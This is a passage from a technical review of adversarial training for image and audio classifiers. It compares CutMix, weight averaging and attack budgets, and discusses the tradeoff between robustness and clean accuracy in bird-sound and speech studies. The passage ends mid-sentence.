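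The study then tested two augmentations, Cutout and Mixup, but not CutMix. Cutout, which blanks a square of the image, reached 53.3% accuracy at its best point and 51.2% at the end of training. Mixup reached 53.7% and 50.9%. Early stopping without either method gave 53.1%. Both methods reduced the drop in accuracy late in training, but neither clearly raised the best accuracy.

### New data and recombined data

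The best evidence for the second premise comes from experiments with generated images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues added images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 to the 50,000 original training images. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so only the variety of the examples changed. They trained for 400 epochs and measured accuracy under AutoAttack.

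| Generated images | Best pass | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The best pass came later as the number of images grew, and with 500,000 images the overfitting was gone. The best accuracy also rose by more than eight points, which early stopping cannot achieve.

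CutMix cannot be expected to do as well as generated images, which show objects that the network has never seen. Pairing 50,000 images gives about 1.25 billion combinations, and the random box adds more, but every pixel still comes from one of the original images. A network that has memorised a particular dog can therefore recognise it from half the picture.

The third premise, about fine detail, comes from comparing CutMix with mixup. Mixup averages the two examples everywhere, which blurs edges and textures, while CutMix changes them only at the border of the box. A robust network may depend on such detail, but this hypothesis concerns images rather than audio.

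### Weight averaging

In 2021, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found a clear gain from CutMix, on the condition that they also averaged the network's parameters over time. Alongside the parameters θ, the developer keeps a second set θ′ and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Training updates θ as usual, and only the finished network uses the averaged weights θ′. With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, or about ten passes through CIFAR10 at the paper's batch size of 512. Averaging needs no extra gradient computations.

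All the networks in the next table used weight averaging. The plain version used only random cropping for augmentation. The evaluation combined APGD with a further targeted attack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| CIFAR10 network | Plain, robust | CutMix, robust | Plain, clean | CutMix, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 52.28% | 83.12% | 80.57% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.52% | 54.80% | 84.68% | 83.35% |
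| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 84.32% | 86.09% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 86.02% | 87.25% |

The two WRNs, which are much wider than the ResNets, gained about three points of robust accuracy and some clean accuracy. The ResNets gained about two points of robust accuracy but lost clean accuracy. Mixup was weaker, gaining 0.9 points on WRN-28-10.

With an ℓ2 budget, which is closer to an SNR limit than an ℓ∞ budget is, CutMix also raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10, from 72.6% to 76.1%. On SVHN it added only 0.5 points. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the small gain to the neighbouring digits in many of those photographs. A pasted box can easily add or hide a digit and make the label wrong. Street and forest recordings that contain several sounds may have the same problem.

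Without weight averaging, CutMix seems to have done slightly worse than plain training. The plain WRN-28-10 scored 53.7%. For CutMix, the paper reports that averaging the outputs of two separately trained networks gave 56.35%, 3.82 points better than one of them alone, so a single network must have scored about 52.5%. Weight averaging added about five points to CutMix but less than one to plain training.

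### Why averaging might help CutMix

Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by treating weight averaging as a way to combine many networks that takes little compute. If several networks are equally accurate but make different mistakes, their combined answer is usually better than that of any single one. Successive versions of one network during training could be combined in this way, but only if the later ones are not much worse than the earlier ones. In plain adversarial training, robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, and the average includes them. With CutMix, accuracy stayed level after the cut in the learning rate.

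Several of their measurements fit this account. Three versions of one network, saved 2,000 steps apart, scored 53.2%, 53.1% and 52.9%, yet on the 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 mistakes that the other two did not. Also as expected, plain training did best at τ = 0.9925, which averages over little more than one pass through the training data, and got worse with longer averages, while CutMix kept improving up to τ = 0.999, the longest average they tried.

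Other details fit less well. Averaging parameters is the same as averaging outputs only if the outputs are roughly linear in the parameters. The paper justifies this assumption by the local linearity of adversarially trained networks, but adversarial training mainly makes a network smoother in its *input*. The three saved versions were also further apart in training than most of the versions in the average, since at τ = 0.999 only about 14% of the average's weight comes from parameters more than 2,000 steps old. Versions closer together in training may differ less.

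One result does not fit well with the idea that averaging helps most when overfitting is mild. With no augmentation, not even cropping, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.3% to 49.7%. This gain was larger than the one with CutMix, even though a network trained without augmentation would be expected to overfit badly. Averaging probably helps in other ways too, such as by smoothing out noisy training steps.

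The explanation for mixup's weakness is that it changes the examples either too little to prevent overfitting or too much for the network to fit them. Its best setting with averaging was α = 0.2, which usually leaves an image close to one of the originals. CutMix worked best with a box 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, so about 39% of the picture came from elsewhere. A network evidently copes better with large replacements than with strong blending. A suggested reason is that fine detail survives inside each piece. Some colour changes that destroy such detail also reduced robustness.

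### What later work changed

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, tested CutMix with and without weight averaging on two smaller networks. They adjusted the box size for each network and averaged the results over three runs. The table compares their results with the earlier ones, each taken at the best point in training.

| Study and network | Averaging | Plain | CutMix | Difference |
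|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | No | 53.7% | about 52.5% | −1.1 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | Yes | 54.4% | 57.5% | +3.1 |
| Li and Spratling, PreAct ResNet-18 | No | 48.2% | 49.7% | +1.5 |
| Li and Spratling, PreAct ResNet-18 | Yes | 49.2% | 50.6% | +1.4 |
| Li and Spratling, WRN-34-1 | No | 45.1% | 45.1% | 0.0 |
| Li and Spratling, WRN-34-1 | Yes | 45.7% | 45.3% | −0.4 |

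CutMix helped the ResNet just as much without averaging as with it, but it did not help the very narrow WRN-34-1 in either case. CutMix also did not fully prevent overfitting. Even with averaging, the ResNet's robust accuracy fell from 50.6% to 47.5% by the end of training.

Li and Spratling explain such differences by an augmentation's *hardness* and *diversity*. To measure hardness, they adversarially train a network without augmentation, then divide its robust accuracy on the original test images by its robust accuracy on the altered ones. If the network scores 40% on the originals and 32% on the altered images, the hardness is 1.25. Diversity is the number of different alterations the augmentation can produce at a given hardness.

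The experiments varied the hardness and diversity of the augmentation separately. For example, they compared blanking a square at the same place in every pass with blanking one of the same size at random places. Random placement gave much better clean and robust accuracy, although each image was no harder. More diversity generally helped. Increasing hardness first raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, and beyond some point it lowered both. A network with more capacity reached that point at a greater hardness. The best square for cutout was 8 pixels wide on WRN-34-1 and 20 on the ResNet.

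This account fits the table reasonably well. CutMix is diverse and hard, so a wide network can benefit from it, while a narrow one struggles to fit the mixed examples. *AROID* (2023) extends the idea by learning during training how strongly to alter each image, on the grounds that the right hardness depends on the network and the training recipe.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) also supports the value of diversity. It uses a version of CIFAR10 where some classes have far fewer images than others. Of the transformations it tested one at a time, only changing the contrast improved robustness, and three made it clearly worse. When transformations were chosen at random from a list, robustness improved as the list grew, even when the list included those three. Many sound collections, including those of bird calls, are similarly unbalanced.

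Even for images, there are now good alternatives to CutMix. Li and Spratling combined flips, shifted crops, changes of colour and shape, and random erasing, none of which mixes two images. On the ResNet without averaging, this gave a robust accuracy of 50.7% at its best point and 50.0% at the end of training. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports that random erasing and a learning rate that rises and falls once are enough to control robust overfitting.

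With enough data, the benefit of CutMix disappears. Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of augmentation after adding a million generated images, with weight averaging throughout. Ordinary cropping and flipping gave 63.35% robust accuracy, and CutMix gave 62.81%. The difference is small but probably real, since five runs of the ordinary version varied by only about 0.12 points. This is consistent with the argument that CutMix helps by reducing overfitting, which the extra data had already done.

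### The result on sound

Lu and colleagues adapted CutMix to audio by cutting and joining two clips, and combined it with adversarial training. In their abstract, they report that this improved robustness on UrbanSound8K, a collection of street sounds, but they do not claim an improvement on any other dataset.

The finding is plausible because UrbanSound8K has less than a fifth as many clips as CIFAR10 has training images, so a network trained on it adversarially may well overfit. By the same reasoning, CutMix may help less on Speech Commands, which is about twelve times larger than UrbanSound8K. But the number of examples is only a rough guide, since BirdSet is larger still and will have very few recordings of some species.

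The size of such an improvement depends heavily on when training stops. On Li and Spratling's ResNet, without weight averaging, CutMix was ahead by 1.5 points when both networks stopped at their best point and by 5.6 points at the end of training, when the network trained without CutMix had overfitted. A developer who already stops early should expect roughly the smaller gain. The abstract specifies neither the stopping rule nor whether the networks used weight averaging, so it is unclear which of the two image findings carries over to sound.

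### Mixing before or after the attack

A developer can mix the clips and then attack the result, or attack each clip and then mix them. Suppose a second of siren replaces part of a barking clip, giving a label of 0.75 bark and 0.25 siren. Mixing first lets the attack search for the perturbation that most increases the loss on the mixed clip and its label. Attacking first produces separate perturbations for the full barking and siren clips. Cutting the clips then removes parts of both perturbations, and what remains is no longer the worst perturbation for the mixed clip. The attacks used in training are therefore weaker, but the mixed examples are easier to fit.

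Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) tried both orders on CIFAR10 in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, training a small network, ResNet-20, with seven-step PGD.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini and Wagner, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 74.9% | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Attack, then CutMix | 72.2% | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| CutMix, then attack | 62.6% | 40.7% | 48.4% |

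An attacker can choose the method that works best against each network, so a network's robust accuracy is at most the lower of its results under the two attacks. If both attacks had the stated budget of 8/255, this limit is 40.6%, 40.6% and 40.7% for the three networks. CutMix made no difference in either order, apart from changing which attack was stronger. Applying CutMix before the attack looks best by a wide margin in the last column, but that column covers only one attack. This order also reduced clean accuracy by 12 points.

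Huang and colleagues conclude that augmenting clean images gives more robustness than augmenting attacked ones. The difference is clear for cutout (36.5% against 27.6% accuracy under PGD), slight for mixup and almost absent for CutMix. The conditions were also difficult for CutMix. ResNet-20 has little capacity, and the mixed versions used a different loss from the unmixed one. Training lasted only 120 epochs, whereas Li and Spratling trained their CutMix networks longer than their others because the CutMix networks converged more slowly. A clean accuracy of 62.6% suggests that the network underfit the mixed and attacked images.

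Liu and colleagues attack the image first, then apply the same cut or blend to the clean image, an augmented copy and the attacked copy, and train the network to give similar outputs for all three. With this method, a large network reached 57.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.1% for standard adversarial training. Attacking first can therefore be part of a successful method, but the extra augmentation and the different loss could account for the whole gain. The tests were also not very strong, since the network was more accurate under the ten-step attack than under the one-step attack.

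### A quiet piece in a loud clip

Sound adds a problem that the image studies do not address, because recordings differ so much in loudness. Suppose CutMix joins three seconds of barking with an RMS of 0.1 to one second of siren with an RMS of 0.01. At 16,000 samples per second, the norm of the mixed clip is:

$$\|x\|_2=\sqrt{48{,}000\times 0.1^2+16{,}000\times 0.01^2}=\sqrt{480+1.6}\approx 21.9$$

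A minimum SNR of 20 dB therefore allows a perturbation with a norm of 2.19. The siren's own norm is only √1.6, or 1.26. If the attacker spends the whole budget on that second, the SNR there is

$$20\log_{10}\frac{1.26}{2.19}\approx -5\text{ dB}$$

and the perturbation is 1.7 times as strong as the siren. The attacker could also cancel the siren exactly, which takes a norm of 1.26, and would still have two-thirds of the energy budget left for the barking.

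A log-mel network is prone to this kind of attack because its gradient is larger where the sound is quieter, here about ten times larger in the siren's second. If the network depends equally on all parts of the spectrogram, the first ℓ2 step puts 97% of its energy into the siren. The energy per sample is proportional to the squared gradient, so the siren's share is 16,000 samples × 100, against 48,000 × 1 for the barking.

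The label still gives the siren a weight of 0.25 after the attacker has erased it. The clip then contains only barking and a second of silence, so the network cannot determine which of the other nine UrbanSound8K classes was there. If the nine are equally likely, the best prediction gives barking 0.75 and splits the remaining 0.25 evenly among them. The loss is then about 1.11, compared with 0.56 if both sounds were audible. Training on many such clips makes the network's predictions uncertain whenever a recording contains a pause.

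An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 doesn't solve the problem, since it still allows an SNR of 0 dB in the quiet second. There are better options:

- **Equalise the loudness first.** If both pieces have an RMS of 0.1, the budget is 2.53, and spending all of it on one second gives an SNR of 14 dB there. The siren stays audible. But this also amplifies the background noise of quiet recordings.
- **Give each piece its own budget.** At 20 dB, the barking gets 2.19 and the siren 0.126. After each attack step, the developer rescales the two parts of the perturbation separately. This takes little extra code and works for any cut.
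- **Attack before mixing.** A four-second siren clip with an RMS of 0.01 has a budget of 0.253. Even if the attack put all of it into the second that CutMix keeps, the SNR there would be 14 dB.

The last option gives a reason to attack before mixing that does not arise in the comparison on images. Its perturbation is weaker, however, so separate budgets look like the better choice if the developer wants to attack the finished mixture. None of these options helps when the cut happens to take a silent stretch from an uneven siren recording.

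### Separating CutMix from weight averaging

An experiment on UrbanSound8K could test the two image findings against each other by training the same network twice with the same multi-step attack, once with CutMix and once without. Weight averaging runs alongside training, so each run produces both an averaged and an unaveraged network, and two runs cover all four combinations.

CutMix's gain with weight averaging minus its gain without averaging was about 4.2 points on WRN-28-10 and about −0.1 points on Li and Spratling's ResNet. A large positive difference for audio classifiers would mean that CutMix is mainly a way of making weight averaging work. A difference near zero would mean that CutMix helps by itself, if it improved results both with and without averaging.

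Several details could spoil the comparison:

- UrbanSound8K comes in ten parts, called folds, which keep excerpts from the same source recording together. The recordings for early stopping should be a whole fold. A random selection would share sources with the training data and could hide the overfitting.
- One fold has about 870 clips, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.7 points. Testing on each fold in turn reduces this to about 0.5, at the cost of twenty training runs.
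- The averaging has to suit the smaller dataset. With a batch size of 512, one pass takes only about 15 steps, so τ = 0.999 would average over some 65 passes instead of ten. A batch size of 64 brings this down to about eight.
- The developer should choose the stopping point separately for each of the four networks, and use more than one attack to do it. Li and Spratling found that one augmentation method fooled the ten-step PGD attack they used for this, which then picked a vulnerable network as the best.
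- Both versions should train for long enough for CutMix to converge, and the mixed clips should have separate budgets for their two pieces.

A third version that only blanks a stretch of each clip would also be worth testing. On Li and Spratling's ResNet without averaging, cutout gained 1.0 points, compared with 1.5 for CutMix. If blanking does nearly as well as CutMix on sound, a developer can avoid the mixed labels and uneven loudness of joined clips.

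## Accuracy on ordinary recordings

Most recordings a classifier receives come from people who are not trying to fool it. In the speaker recognition experiment of Jati and colleagues, ten-step PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 92% and raised accuracy under a 100-step attack from 0% to 43%. If all errors are equally bad, this training is worthwhile once attackers supply more than about 4% of the recordings. If clean accuracy fell by 20 points instead of two, the threshold would be about 32%.

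Audio studies report that adversarial training changes average test accuracy by anything from a large loss to a clear gain, and theorists disagree about whether a loss is necessary. *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations*, however, describes a loss as well established.

### Why robustness might cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which a loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has d faint features, each a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

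With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single faint feature predicts the label only 51% of the time. The average of all the faint features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every faint feature toward the wrong label, which makes the average almost always wrong. The strong feature is far too large for this attacker to reverse, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

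No classifier can do well on both measures. If its clean accuracy is 1 − δ, then against this attacker

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For a clean accuracy of 99%, the limit is 19%. The reasoning is short:

1. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of inputs. A classifier with a total error of 1% can fail on at most a fifth of these, so in at least four-fifths of them it trusts the faint features over the strong one.
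2. In the other 95% of inputs, the attacker reverses the faint features. The classifier now sees the same kind of disagreement as in step 1, and again trusts the faint features at least four-fifths of the time. This time they are wrong.
3. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of that 95%, which is 19%. If it makes some of its clean errors on other inputs, the limit is even lower.

More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for another artificial task, where adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in a special case.

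Tsipras and colleagues also trained image networks on datasets of different sizes. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. With more examples, it improved clean accuracy less and eventually reduced it. They suggest that the perturbations act as useful augmentation when data are scarce.

### When classes are well separated

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real datasets differ from this task, in which the classes overlap because the faint features can take any value in either class. If any two examples from different classes were at least 2r apart, a classifier could choose the class of the nearest example. If an attacker moves an example by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct. This classifier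 would therefore be perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r.

They measured these distances in four image datasets. In CIFAR10, the closest two training images from different classes had an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212. Half that distance, r, is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget of 0.031. The house-number dataset had the smallest margin, with an r of 0.047 for the same budget, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

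The proof assumes that the classifier knows every possible member of each class, whereas a real developer has only a finite sample. It shows that accuracy and robustness are compatible on such data, but not that training can achieve both. Adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR10 from 93.8% to 83.5% in experiments by Yang and colleagues. The network classified 99.8% of its unperturbed training images correctly, so the drop reflected worse generalisation to new images.

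Methods that improve generalisation recovered part of the lost accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy on images of house numbers from 91.7% to 93.1%, and its accuracy under PGD from 54.2% to 57.9%. Ordinary training without dropout gave 95.9% clean accuracy.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, prove that in linear regression, training on perturbed examples can increase the error on unperturbed ones, even when every label is correct and a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists. They also prove that robust self-training avoids this. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to generalisation and emphasises the amount of training data. *On the tradeoff between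 robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) credits Nakkiran with another explanation, that the models are too simple to be both accurate and robust.

These results are compatible because robustness requires some loss of accuracy on certain tasks but not on others. Current methods often lose accuracy even where they don't have to. Images still show a loss. In *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), standard PGD training of a small network on CIFAR10 gave 82.9% clean accuracy and 46.7% under AutoAttack. The paper's new method raised these only to 83.7% and 47.9%. One part of the method uses smaller perturbations for images already close to the boundary between classes, because full-sized ones hurt clean accuracy there and added almost no robustness.

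### Are sounds well separated?

Yang and colleagues measured only images, but we can roughly estimate the distance between sounds. Two unrelated waveforms with the same ℓ2 norm are √2 times that norm apart. A perturbation half this size has an SNR of 3 dB, so a typical siren and a typical dog bark are easily separated at a budget of 20 dB.

We can infer little from this about how hard the task is to learn, because two unrelated sirens are just as far apart. A 1,000 Hz tone that starts half a millisecond late is even further from the original tone than an unrelated sound is. Almost any two waveforms are far apart, and a classifier that looked for the nearest waveform would be useless.

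Separation fails when two clips share a background. In the forest recording, the bird call is 20 dB weaker than the wind, so a perturbation budget of 20 dB is enough to remove it. A classifier that detects the call cannot be robust on this clip, so Tsipras and colleagues' argument that robustness can conflict with accuracy applies here.

### Familiar and unfamiliar recording conditions

Both sides of this debate assume that the test data come from the same source as the training data, as they do in many audio studies. Jati and colleagues, for example, trained on 90% of each speaker's recordings and tested on the other 10%.

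Recordings in deployment often differ from the training data in microphone, room and background noise. Adversarial training could then improve clean accuracy. In the artificial task, suppose a new microphone removes all the information from the faint features. The classifier that averages them drops from 99.9% to 50%, while the robust classifier, which uses the strong feature, stays at 95%. If the new conditions damaged the strong feature instead, the robust classifier would do worse. Adversarial training should therefore help under new conditions only if they disturb the same features that a small perturbation can.

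BirdSet, with its close-up training recordings and fixed-microphone test recordings, allows a test of this idea.

### The bird sound experiments

The most detailed study of performance on unperturbed recordings is Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues' *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics* (2025, since revised). They trained two types of network, each with about 88 million parameters. ConvNeXt is a standard convolutional network. AudioProtoPNet has the same main body but scores a species by comparing parts of the clip with 20 learned prototypes of that species. For each of seven test sets, with 21 to 132 species, they trained separate networks on recordings of the same species, using at most 500 per species.

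Their training objective combines TRADES with adversarial perturbation of the parameters:

$$\min_\theta\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta),f_{\theta+v}(x)\big)\right]$$

Here v shifts the parameters of each layer by up to 0.5% of their norm, in whichever direction raises the loss. The aim is a network that still works when its parameters change slightly, which tends to improve generalisation. With λ = 1, both terms have equal weight.

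The one-step attack can change each entry of the rescaled spectrogram by up to 0.1. Before rescaling, the values have a standard deviation of 13.2, presumably in decibels, so this budget is about 1.3 dB.

Heinrich and colleagues compared two versions of this attack. The output-space version raises the classification loss. The embedding-space version ignores the labels and changes the network's internal representation, an 8 by 19 grid of vectors. It maximises the average distance between the clean vectors z and the perturbed vectors z′ over all 152 positions:

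$$D_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{152}\sum_{i=1}^{152}\left(1-\max\left(0,\frac{z_i\cdot z'_i}{\|z_i\|_2\|z'_i\|_2}\right)\right)$$

The distance at a position is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if the angle between them is 90° or more.

The performance measure is class mean average precision (cmAP), which suits clips with several birds. For each species, the network's scores rank all the test clips. At each clip that contains the species, one calculates the share of clips up to and including that rank that contain it. The average of these shares is the species' average precision. If a species occurs in two clips, ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The cmAP is the mean of the average precisions of all species, so a rare bird counts as much as a common one.

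The next table gives the cmAP on clean recordings after ordinary, embedding-space and output-space training, in that order. The shift is an estimate of how much the test recordings differ from the training recordings, based on representations from Perch 2.0, a separate bird sound network.

| Test recordings | Shift | ConvNeXt | AudioProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon basin | 10,925 | 0.25 / 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.30 / 0.32 |
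| Colombia and Costa Rica | 9,368 | 0.34 / 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.38 / 0.40 |
| NIPS4Bplus (Europe) | 8,724 | 0.68 / 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada | 7,974 | 0.31 / 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.30 / 0.32 / 0.35 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 7,945 | 0.37 / 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.37 / 0.41 / 0.44 |
| Hawaii | 7,692 | 0.24 / 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.26 / 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 7,621 | 0.46 / 0.43 / 0.47 | 0.46 / 0.48 / 0.50 |
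| Mean | | 0.38 / 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.41 / 0.42 |

Output-space training raised the mean by 0.03 for ConvNeXt and 0.04 for AudioProtoPNet, relative gains of about 8% and 11%. These gains were in addition to any from the random augmentation already used in ordinary training. The table shows only the best of five training runs for each network, chosen by validation loss, and doesn't give the spread between runs. Differences of 0.01 may therefore be due to chance, but gains of 0.05 to 0.07 in both networks are less likely to be.

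### Did the recording shift cause the gains?

Heinrich and colleagues report that gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for embedding-space training and 0.43 for output-space training. This is weak evidence, because with seven test sets a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

There are also clear exceptions for output-space training. Sapsucker Woods had the largest average gain but only the fifth-largest shift, while NIPS4Bplus gained almost nothing despite having the third-largest shift. An eighth set, from Powdermill Nature Reserve, gained 0.09 to 0.10 with a shift of only 7,924. Heinrich and colleagues reasonably left it out of the correlation because they had used it to choose the budget. Including it would lower the output-space correlation from 0.43 to about 0.24.

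Top-1 accuracy, the share of clips in which the highest-scoring species is present, gives the shift explanation some support. After output-space training, ConvNeXt's top-1 accuracy rose from 50% to 59% in the Amazon basin but fell on the two sets with the smallest shifts, from 61% to 53% in the High Sierra and from 38% to 33% in Hawaii. AudioProtoPNet also lost accuracy on those two sets. Averaged over all seven sets, top-1 accuracy rose slightly for both networks.

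Scarce data could also explain the gains, as in Tsipras and colleagues' experiments with small training sets. Many bird species have far fewer than 500 recordings, and cmAP gives them the same weight as common species. This explanation would fit the High Sierra results, where cmAP rose while top-1 accuracy, which depends more on common species, fell.

It is also unclear how much the input attack contributed. On the Powdermill recordings, Heinrich and colleagues tried output-space budgets from 0.001 to 0.2:

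| Network | Ordinary | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| AudioProtoPNet | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Networks trained with a budget of 0.001 achieved about two-thirds of the best gain, although this budget lets an entry change by only about 0.013 dB. Ten-step attacks of that size still reduced the ordinary networks' cmAP by about 15%. But the ordinary networks also trained without the parameter perturbation and the second loss term, and either could account for much of the gain. Training a network with both of these but no input attack would separate their effects from that of the attack.

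### Better on clean recordings, but still easy to fool

Heinrich and colleagues then attacked the networks with ten-step PGD. Their robustness score compares the cmAP on attacked and clean recordings:

$$\text{score}=\exp\left(1-\frac{\text{clean cmAP}}{\text{attacked cmAP}}\right)$$

The score is 1 if the attack does no damage, but it does not equal the share of cmAP that remains. A network that keeps half of its clean cmAP gets a score of exp(1 − 2), or 0.37. A score of 0.15 means the network kept about 35% of its clean cmAP, and 0.01 means it kept about 18%.

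The table gives the scores for AudioProtoPNet, the more robust of the two networks, after ordinary and output-space training.

| Attack budget | Output attack, ordinary | Output attack, adversarial | Embedding attack, ordinary | Embedding attack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
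| 0.1 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.13 |

Against output-space attacks, every network scored below 0.01 at budgets of 0.05 and above, however it was trained. The adversarially trained networks therefore failed at half the budget used in their training, which was 0.1. AudioProtoPNet lost more than 82% of its cmAP, falling from 0.42 to less than about 0.08. Ten steps from a single random start is also a fairly weak test, and a longer attack would probably do more damage.

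Adversarial training can thus work as augmentation without making a network robust at the budget used in training. Better results on field recordings don't show that the network is harder to fool, and the training budget is not a measure of its robustness. The networks did become more robust at a budget of 0.01, where AudioProtoPNet kept about 35% of its cmAP instead of 22%.

Besides the weak one-step training attack, the loss could be partly responsible, because its robustness term has a weight of only 1, whereas image studies often use 6.

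Embedding-space training gave little protection even against embedding-space attacks. At a budget of 0.05, AudioProtoPNet scored 0.09 after embedding-space training and 0.56 after output-space training. This may be because the embedding-space attack, like the one in TRADES, has no gradient at the clean recording. The random changes to the parameters create one, but a single step may not find a very damaging direction.

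### Stability of the prototypes

AudioProtoPNet can explain a prediction by showing which prototype matched which part of the clip. These explanations are unreliable if an attacker can use a tiny perturbation to produce a match with a prototype of their choice. Heinrich and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks that pushed the part of the representation most similar to a randomly chosen prototype closer to that prototype.

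At a budget of 0.1, the attack reduced the distance to the chosen prototype by about 23% after ordinary training and about 6% after output-space training. Even the ordinary network was therefore hard to push all the way to a chosen prototype, although the attack badly damaged its classifications. At the same budget, a combined score for classification and stability, again from 0 to 1, was 0.27 after ordinary training, 0.37 after embedding-space training and 0.65 after output-space training. At a budget of 0.01, the three scores were practically equal.

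### Why other audio studies report losses

By contrast, the networks in *VIC-KD* (Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) became much more robust and lost a little clean accuracy. The researchers trained four networks on Speech Commands with TRADES and tested them on held-out clips from the same collection. The attack combined three of AutoAttack's four parts, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0015 on the waveform. The table shows the version with 12 classes.

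| Network | Parameters | Clean, ordinary | Clean, TRADES | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 94.4 million | 99.1% | 97.6% | 9.4% | 93.8% |
| WavLM | 94.4 million | 98.9% | 98.0% | 6.5% | 94.8% |
| XVector | 80,400 | 96.4% | 94.7% | 3.1% | 80.3% |
| TC-ResNet | 67,700 | 95.0% | 93.7% | 2.7% | 79.3% |

With all 35 words, accuracy on clean recordings fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points. The two large networks had been pretrained on other speech, which may be why they combined accuracy and robustness so well.

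Guimarães and colleagues also trained the small networks to match the representations of a large one, using recordings with added noise and echo. XVector then reached 96.5% clean and 86.1% robust accuracy, so its clean accuracy was no longer lower than with ordinary training. A fairer comparison is with a small network trained to match the same large one without adversarial training, which had 96.8% clean accuracy and almost no robustness. By that comparison, adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy by about 0.3 points.

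Results for speech recognisers can vary widely. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reports that ten-step PGD training with a budget of 0.004 raised the word error rate on clean speech from 10.7% to 31.5%. The recogniser had only five hours of training data, so scarce data does not guarantee that adversarial training will improve accuracy on clean speech. In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020), by contrast, adversarial training lowered the error rate on regular data by 1.8 points, from 18.3%.

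The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Test recordings | Training perturbation | Clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues | Same speakers | Waveform, ten steps | 2 points lower |
| Guimarães and colleagues | Same collection | Waveform, TRADES | 0.2 to 1.8 points lower |
| Alfonso Sallo and colleagues | Same collections | Spectrogram, one step | 7 to 29 points lower |
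| Heinrich and colleagues | Different conditions | Spectrogram, one step | cmAP 0.03 to 0.04 higher |

No study in the table tested the same networks under both familiar and new recording conditions, so it is unclear whether the conditions explain the differences in accuracy. The improved speech recogniser and the gain that Jati and colleagues found with adversarial Lipschitz regularisation suggest that accuracy can improve without a change in conditions. Lu and colleagues also report no loss of clean accuracy for ship sounds.

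Researchers have tested some of the other differences, at least within one task:

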